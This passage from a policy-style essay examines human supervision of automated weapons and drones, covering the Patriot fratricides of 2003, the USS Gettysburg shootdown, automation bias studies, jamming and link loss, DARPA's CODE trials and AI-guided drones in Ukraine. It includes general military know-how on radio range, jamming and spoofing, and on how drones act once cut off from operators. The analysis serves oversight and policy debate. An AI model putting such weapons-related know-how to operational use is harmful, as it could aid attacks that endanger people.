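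The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), those criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of only the ones Iraq was known to have.

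The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment automatically sent a "friend or foe" query, which allied aircraft answer with a coded signal, but received no answer. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still coming from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture and depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

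According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different things. For example, one may cover the whole approach and the other only the last moments when firing would still work. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

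Commanders then left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, in Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, but the interceptor's seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

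US Central Command gave a different account in its summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, that each group's report made the others "increasingly confident", and that the command centre ordered two missiles launched. If Hawley is right, the safeguard put a human in the loop, but he did not know that his order was the approval to fire. If Central Command is right, the three groups agreed because they all had the same wrong classification, so the extra reviewers increased confidence without adding information.

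### What the inquiries blamed

None of the published findings attributes the deaths to a careless crew. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules. The British inquiry listed as contributing factors the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, the battery's isolation, the missing codes, the faulty transponder, the aircraft's routing and misleading instructions to aircrews. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at battalion headquarters, which Hawley thought unwarranted, but Central Command took no disciplinary action.

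The Defense Science Board (2005) blamed poor friend-or-foe equipment, air-defence systems that barely shared information, and largely automatic operation that crews had learned to trust. It also rated Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. The crews had good reason to trust the software against missiles, but allied flights far outnumbered enemy missiles, by about 41,000 to nine.

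When friendly flights far outnumber missiles, even excellent software can be a poor guide. If it mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, over 41,000 flights it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. A crew told that the software is "right 99.99 per cent of the time" would not expect that. In the actual record, two of the 11 engagements by American batteries, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

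Hawley concludes, more harshly, that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The rules required "positive human control", but in his experience that could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console. He had warned of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. His criticism of the Army that fielded Patriot is fair, although even a perfectly trained crew would have had a minute at most and no signal from the aircraft's transponder.

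A similar incident happened at sea two decades later, on 22 December 2024, when the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was about to land on its own carrier and narrowly missed a second. Hours after a real attack, the crew had mistaken the first jet for a cruise missile. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not know that the ship's friend-or-foe system was failing. The captain had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him recover it. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that investigators blamed the captain most, but also the crew's over-reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The captain himself decided to shoot, so requiring human consent did not prevent the error.

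### Reassurance without control

A government could truthfully describe the Gettysburg, and on Hawley's account even the battery that killed Lieutenant White, as having a human in the loop. *Humanwashing*, by Wilson and colleagues, attacks such descriptions and compares them to greenwashing, because they put a system in the best possible light without disclosing what the person can do. In civilian law, European data-protection rules give people certain rights only when a decision is "solely" automated, so Wilson and colleagues worry that adding a token human removes those rights.

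They support the charge with a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in decision-making tasks. Where the AI was better than the people, adding the people lowered performance. Human oversight may still be useful, since the average covers a wide range of tasks and few of them resemble a patrol over a border. But anyone who claims a benefit from a supervisor has to show it for the system in question.

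*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report on AI weapons by Americans for Responsible Innovation, traces the problem to procurement. It blames brittle or opaque software on design rather than the operator, and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. It therefore calls for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Patriot's broad classification criteria support this argument. The standby order is a partial exception, because commanders changed the conditions of oversight within days, though their own officer misunderstood the change.

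Even for uninhabited vehicles, which do have a real control loop, we would treat "human in the loop" as an empty description unless it comes with some facts: how long the supervisor has to decide, what she can see besides the software's label, what happens if she does nothing, and how often she refuses when the software proposes something wrong. The last is the most informative, and armed forces rarely publish it.

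### Automation that adapts to the supervisor

Adaptive automation could take over tasks when the supervisor is overloaded and return some when she is idle. There is laboratory evidence for both uses. Porat and colleagues cite work by Wilson and Russell in which help adapted to the individual operator had more potential than help set for the average person. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that people on a simulated flight task caught more automation failures after briefly doing the automated part by hand. Handing work back might also slow the loss of skills, though one session is too short to show that.

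According to Hawley, the second Patriot shootdown resulted from a setting that the officer in charge had forgotten or never known about. Settings that change by themselves would be even easier to lose track of. Porat and colleagues describe an experiment by Calhoun and others in which people did better when two closely linked tasks had the same level of automation, so an adaptive system should probably change the level for linked tasks together.

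### Explanations from the vehicles

If the automation explains a bad proposal, the supervisor might notice that the reasoning is wrong. Joseph Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people choose between two plans that an agent proposed for a group of uninhabited vehicles. When the display also gave the agent's reasoning, people accepted more of the good recommendations and rejected more of the bad ones, without reporting a higher workload.

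The results were less encouraging with the search drones. When two events happened together, 64 per cent of crowd workers understood both with short explanations, but only 48 per cent did with detailed ones. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also concluded that explanations made automation bias worse, but their experiment cannot establish this because it had no missions without explanations for comparison. It does show that an explanation can leave most people believing that a person is present when no one is.

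The difference between the tasks probably matters, because people comparing two plans can weigh reasons, while people watching four drones for 90 seconds mostly complained that things happened too fast. Explanations have been useful in simulated planning, but we would not count on them to stop a hurried approval. When deciding on a strike, the supervisor needs the picture itself more than the software's account of it.

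### Practice with failures

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated life-support plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the computer make a few wrong diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. This training reduced the risk of following a wrong diagnosis but did not remove it.

The Army tried a version of this after 2003. Trainees now practise incidents like the two shootdowns and learn to question the software's classification. But when a unit tested new Patriot software in 2006, errors of the same kind were still "all-too-frequent", and Hawley reported in 2017 that they continued to appear whenever a test departed from its script. He blamed short training and a habit of moving people to other posts before they became proficient. So a little practice with known failures was not enough for Patriot crews, and their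 record doesn't show what thorough practice would achieve. Bainbridge also saw that nobody can rehearse a failure that nobody has imagined. After the Gettysburg shootdown, the US Navy began 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million on correcting software, but neither figure shows whether crews now catch more mistakes.

### Measuring whether a team is ready

A commander needs to know before a mission whether the supervisors can do their job. *Team Metrics* (van Miltenburg, Martin and colleagues, 2024), a NATO conference paper, calls for measures of teaming, coordination and readiness in groups of people and uninhabited aircraft. So far this is a proposal without results to support it. The wrong measure can also do harm. Before 2003, Patriot crews counted as ready if they could carry out set drills, which an Army inquiry later criticised as "rote".

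We would measure directly how often a supervisor catches the automation's mistakes, by planting wrong proposals in realistic exercises and counting how many she refuses. This takes many trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that she catches at least nine in ten, she would have to catch 29 out of 29. Airport security services similarly insert images of imaginary weapons into X-ray scans, which also gives the screeners something to find. On an armed aircraft, planted proposals would be safe only with the weapon disconnected, and a supervisor who knows it is disconnected may behave differently.

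### Fewer vehicles per person

The simplest remedy is to give each person less to supervise. In a simulated control room, Porat and colleagues compared experienced military operators working alone with teams controlling the same number of vehicles. The teams generally did better, but a single operator did better when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped, because a team then had to spend time coordinating. The fall in checking when two drones reported at once also suggests that a lower load would help.

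Giving each supervisor fewer vehicles is the best-supported remedy for overload, but it gives up the staff savings that motivated the arrangement. It doesn't help on a quiet shift, when fewer vehicles leave even less to keep the supervisor alert. It also would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down had only one symbol to think about. They needed a second source of information and more time to use it.

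## What happens when the link fails or there is no time to ask

A supervisor receives information about her vehicles and sends them orders over a link that an enemy will try to break. Even with a perfect link, some events are over before a person can understand them. For both reasons, a human has to decide earlier, sometimes before launch.

### Range, bandwidth and delay

The radio signals that control most small drones travel in nearly straight lines. Over flat ground, an antenna on a 10-metre mast can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from about 54 km away. If the drone drops to 5 metres to attack, the curve of the Earth reduces the range to about 22 km, and hills or buildings reduce it much further. The link is therefore often weakest in the last moments of an attack. A satellite or a relay aircraft can extend the range.

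As a link's bandwidth (the amount of data it can carry per second) falls, the supervisor loses the evidence before she loses the software's conclusion. Suppose a video feed needs two million bits a second and interference leaves only 100,000. The aircraft can then send one 100-kilobyte still picture every eight seconds, while a message reading "hostile vehicle, 94 per cent" still arrives almost at once.

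Delay is a smaller problem for a supervisor than for a pilot. An order to search a valley is just as useful two seconds late, but a lorry at 60 km/h moves 33 metres in that time, which matters a great deal to someone steering after it. A command sent through a satellite 36,000 km up takes about a quarter of a second to arrive, the returning picture takes as long again, and the equipment adds more. In the 1960s William Ferrell, who worked with Sheridan, found that people using a remote arm with a delay would make a small movement, then stop and wait to see the result.

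### Jamming

A jammer drowns out a signal with noise, and it is usually closer to the drone than the operator is. Suppose a drone is 1 km from a jammer and 20 km from its operator, and the jammer and operator transmit with the same power. Received power falls with the square of the distance in open air, so at the drone the jammer's signal is 400 times as strong as the operator's. Video from the drone may still get through after commands to it are blocked, letting the operator see what the drone is doing but not stop it, because the jammer is about as far from the operator's receiver as the drone is.

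Jammers also block satellite navigation, whose signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. A more elaborate attack, called spoofing, replaces the real signals with false ones. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran used spoofing to capture an American RQ-170 drone in 2011 by making it land in the wrong place, but American officials blamed a malfunction.

### What a vehicle can do when cut off

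| Behaviour | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The mission can wait and the vehicle knows its position | The enemy can send it home with a jammer, or follow it to its operators |
| Wait | The interruption is likely to be short | It uses up fuel and is easy to hit |
| Continue the approved plan | The route or target is unlikely to change | Nobody can correct the plan or call it off |
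| Act on authority given before launch | New events are likely and mistakes are tolerable | The software meets a situation that no person has judged |

One vehicle can combine these behaviours. An unarmed aircraft over the border could keep searching and send its video later, while the armed aircraft could continue its patrol but return without firing its missile.

The hardest case is a strike the supervisor has already approved. If the link fails and a bus then pulls up beside the target, she cannot withdraw her approval. Designers could make the approval lapse unless the aircraft receives a fresh signal every few seconds, but then an enemy could stop any strike that depends on the signal with a cheap jammer. If they instead let the aircraft choose targets once it is cut off, a jammer, a storm or a broken antenna can remove the person from the decision.

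The 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 barred semi-autonomous weapons on uninhabited vehicles from selecting new targets when communications fail. We would extend the principle so that losing the link never adds to a vehicle's authority. A commander who wants a vehicle to act alone should say so before launch and accept that it may also act alone while the link is working.

### CODE

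The American programme Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) tried to keep groups of aircraft useful after they lost contact. DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) set the goal of one person commanding six or more aircraft. The aircraft would recommend actions, and the supervisor would approve them, reject them or ask for more data.

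That arrangement needs a communications link, so the later trials tested what happened without one. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests in Arizona with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. A mission commander gave the aircraft objectives and supervised them at first. When they lost communications and satellite navigation, the aircraft divided the work among themselves, searched, and engaged planned targets and others that appeared during the mission.

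In CODE's final demonstration, in February 2019, six real Tigershark aircraft flew with up to 14 simulated ones. Before CODE, an aircraft that lost contact went back to its last programmed mission, according to DARPA (2019). CODE let the group share information and change its plan in response to new threats.

These trials tested coordination seriously but were a weaker test of judgement. The targets and threats were virtual, so there were no real refugees to mistake for soldiers. The Tigersharks also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft the software was meant for. DARPA's announcements give no rate of wrong engagements. They do show that the supervisor could approve each action, a central part of the 2015 design, only while the link held. If a pop-up target was found after the link failed, her only control over the response was through the objectives and rules she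 had already given.

### A time budget for three requests

Even when the link works, there must be enough time for the picture to arrive and wait in the queue, for the supervisor to understand it and decide, and for the order to be sent and carried out.

Suppose three armed aircraft each find a lorry carrying rockets at the same moment. All three lorries will reach a town in five minutes, and the supervisor will not risk a strike once they are there. As before, she needs two minutes to examine each proposal.

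| Seconds needed | First request | Second request | Third request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture reaches her | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Request waits in the queue | 0 | 120 | 240 |
| She works out what she is seeing | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| She decides | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Her order reaches the aircraft | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Missile flies to the target | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 160 | 280 | 400 |

The supervisor answers the first request well before the deadline and the second with 20 seconds to spare, but answers the third 100 seconds too late. A perfect link would save only ten seconds. A second supervisor would reduce the time to the third answer to 280 seconds. The supervisor could also answer all three in time by cutting each examination to 86 seconds, which is tempting because no one would see any harm at the time.

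The table also assumes that she notices the requests at once. If they went unnoticed for as long as the average overlooked problem in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, she would answer even the first one late.

If the operator does not consent to an attack before time runs out, the force loses the opportunity, and the lorry it would have attacked may fire its rockets later. Waiting for consent is much harder to justify when a missile is already on its way.

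### Weapons that already fire on automatic

A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can detect a cruise missile skimming the waves from about 28 km away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in a little over 90 seconds. The ship's last defence may be Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the US Navy in 1980. Its range is about 2 km, so it has about seven seconds to stop the missile. Crews can therefore set Phalanx to find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used one against a missile that had come within about a mile.

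Tank crews have even less time. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away arrives in about a third of a second, roughly as long as a person takes to press a button after seeing a light. Israel's Trophy system detects and intercepts such weapons automatically.

In these cases, a person decides when to switch the system on and what it may shoot at. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes how crews of American ships with the Aegis air-defence system write rules beforehand for which radar tracks the ship may engage automatically. The crew can still stop the system from firing.

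Narrow rules make mistakes less likely but do not prevent them. During an Iraqi missile attack in 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse missiles, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri. The Patriot shootdowns also show that a crewed aircraft can match the criteria for a missile.

Speed is a weaker argument for automation against slower threats. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres a second takes more than nine minutes to cover the same 28 km. A supervisor has ample time to examine one drone, but at two minutes each she can examine only four before they arrive. The case for automatic fire against slow drones therefore depends on how many come at once, and a crew could leave the system on manual until there are too many to examine in time.

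### Moving the decision earlier

When approving each action takes too long, the supervisor can instead watch and object. When she cannot do that either, the vehicles can act within limits she set before launch. These changes weaken some arguments for keeping a person in the loop more than others.

| The supervisor's part | What she gives up | Which arguments for a person survive |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | Nothing, if she has time to look | All of them |
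| Watches and can object | Protection when she is busy or cut off, because silence now permits the action | Command; law and accountability, if she has a real chance to object; the moral argument only for targets she examines |
| Sets area, duration and target type beforehand | Everything she would have learned or changed after launch | Command; law, while the facts she judged stay true; accountability, if records show who set the limits |

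The practical argument is weakened most. If a ceasefire begins at noon but the aircraft left at eleven and lost contact, the supervisor may know about the ceasefire but can't call the aircraft back. The moral argument also largely stops applying at the last step.

Tight limits on area and time can greatly reduce the danger. Suppose civilian lorries enter a search area at a rate of two per square kilometre per hour, and the software mistakes one in 100 for a military lorry. In a two-hour search of ten square kilometres, 40 lorries will enter, and the chance of at least one mistake is 33 per cent. In a half-hour search of two square kilometres, two will enter, and the chance is 2 per cent. A cap on the number of strikes would limit the total damage but would not prevent the first mistake.

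A limit works only if the vehicle can detect when it has reached that limit. A time limit requires only a clock, but an aircraft that has lost satellite navigation may not detect that it has left its area. The independent rule check that Grosvenor and colleagues propose suits limits on position, time and number of shots. Limits on target type are harder to enforce because a learned model has to recognise the target, and Grosvenor and colleagues warn that such models can be confidently wrong in conditions they were not trained on. We would therefore not rely on a target-type limit alone when civilians may be present.

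### The last stretch in Ukraine

Jamming has made automatic guidance common in the war in Ukraine. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot known as Mex described a 20 km strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank and said it would have been impossible without automatic guidance. According to Trench Art, short-range explosive drones began to get AI guidance on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

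Usually, a pilot flies the drone most of the way and software steers it at the end. With one Ukrainian interceptor drone, the pilot confirms the target on screen from up to 2 km away and presses a button. The drone then flies itself to the target, though the pilot can still control its thrust or blow it up. At 200 km/h, the last 2 km take 36 seconds. If the link fails during that time, a person has already chosen the target, but the pilot can no longer call off the attack.

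Ukraine still flew its drones this way in June 2026, according to Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report on AI and jamming. Valle added that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily. Some units have gone further. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("It is no longer possible to stop development", 2026), soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said their Bumblebee drones could work with or without a pilot, even under jamming.

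Drones can also navigate without satellite signals. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) cites the Ukrainian defence ministry's description of drones that use onboard cameras to compare roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images. Besides helping a drone reach its target, this could let it stay within a set area while cut off from its operator.

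Other units have protected the link itself. Fibre-optic drones trail a cable, so there is no radio signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that they made up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth. The cable keeps the pilot in control to the end of the flight, but it does not by itself let one pilot fly several drones.

### How many people per group of drones

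The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software that coordinates small groups of drones. Its founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One in 2025 that users had carried out more than 70,000 operations with it and that a mission now took three people instead of nine.

An officer who uses the software confirmed the second figure but not the first. To Vima's *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says his unit had used it more than a hundred times, usually with one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. Three people running three drones is one person per drone instead of three, which is a large reduction but not yet one person supervising many. Other units had used up to eight drones at once, and the company had tested 25.

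Swarmer says a human decides whether to pull the trigger. In the officer's account, the operator gives the drones a zone to search and a command to engage, and the software chooses which drone drops its bomb and when. It is unclear from the account whether the operator gives the command before or after the drones have found the enemy position. If the command comes first, the operator approves a zone and a type of target before anyone has seen the position.

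Other reports give higher ratios. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group had one operator run a raid by five bombers because it was short of people. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes cargo drones that take off one after another and fly software-planned routes without satellite navigation. One operator switches between them and takes manual control only in the final minutes. Staggered take-offs should help, because the drones need the operator at different times. The ministry says one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, but gives no group size or loss rate. It also calls the drones invulnerable to electronic warfare, which seems too strong for a system that relies on "secure communications".

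Using many drones at once does not imply a high ratio of drones to operators. According to Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), Russia's attacks with hundreds of Shahed drones consist mainly of aircraft following assigned routes, and neither Russia nor Ukraine has coordinated groups of drones on a large scale.

The American firm Shield AI says its Hivemind software replanned routes and reassigned targets between two types of drone without human intervention during a test in Oklahoma, according to InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026) (in English, "AI controls combat drones in a swarm for the first time"). In the same test, one drone flew high and relayed new orders to the others when jamming blocked the direct signal from the ground. Such a relay would be equally useful when a human supervises the drones, because it could keep her in contact with them.

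### Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation. Operators had sent the drone to the station, and onboard software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, chose the target in the final part of the flight. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and never reached the tanks. Researchers reported finding terrain images and code listing target types on a recovered computer module.

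Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reported that experts believed the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. No human made the final choice, but people had chosen the petrol station and the type of target, and how humane such advance limits are depends on who sets them. A pilot with a live picture might have steered around the building, turned away after seeing people, or hit the tanks and killed more people.

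On 2 December 2026, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs, killing nine people. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, said that jammers had blocked both satellite navigation and radio control, so the drones were picking targets with their own guidance and hitting the city essentially "anywhere" (NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026)). He inferred this largely from the pattern of the strikes, but deliberate attacks on scattered targets could produce the same pattern. If he is right, the drones kept attacking after the defenders' jamming had cut off their operators' control.

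### Obsolete control or tighter limits

Some developers expect human operators to disappear. Swarmer has said its goal is to replace all drone operators, although Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, found that nobody would predict when. The argument is that jamming will spread, weapons will get faster, and a force that waits for approval will lose to one that does not. This is already correct for the last seven seconds of a missile's flight, and training will not change it.

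This argument for autonomy is much less convincing for attacks. Most attacks can wait or fail without disaster, and cables, relays and locking on to a target that a pilot has chosen all keep a person involved despite jamming. The National Guard's move to fibre-optic drones is evidence that jamming leaves options other than autonomy. An army short of pilots may still prefer autonomy, but because it requires fewer people rather than because the link might fail.

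The other reading is that limits set beforehand should become tighter as the chance to correct a mistake shrinks. The military disadvantage is that vehicles with narrow limits miss targets, and an enemy who works out the limits can stay just outside them. A government that does not mind killing civilians will not adopt such limits on an engineer's recommendation. We still think this is the better rule for attacks on land, because a vehicle that has lost its link cannot learn that the situation has changed.

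A supervisor should set limits she would accept even if the link never came back. Before an armed aircraft enters a valley where a jammer could cut the link, she might let it attack one rocket launcher that she has examined, but only within the next ten minutes and only if the launcher has not moved. Otherwise the aircraft should return without firing.
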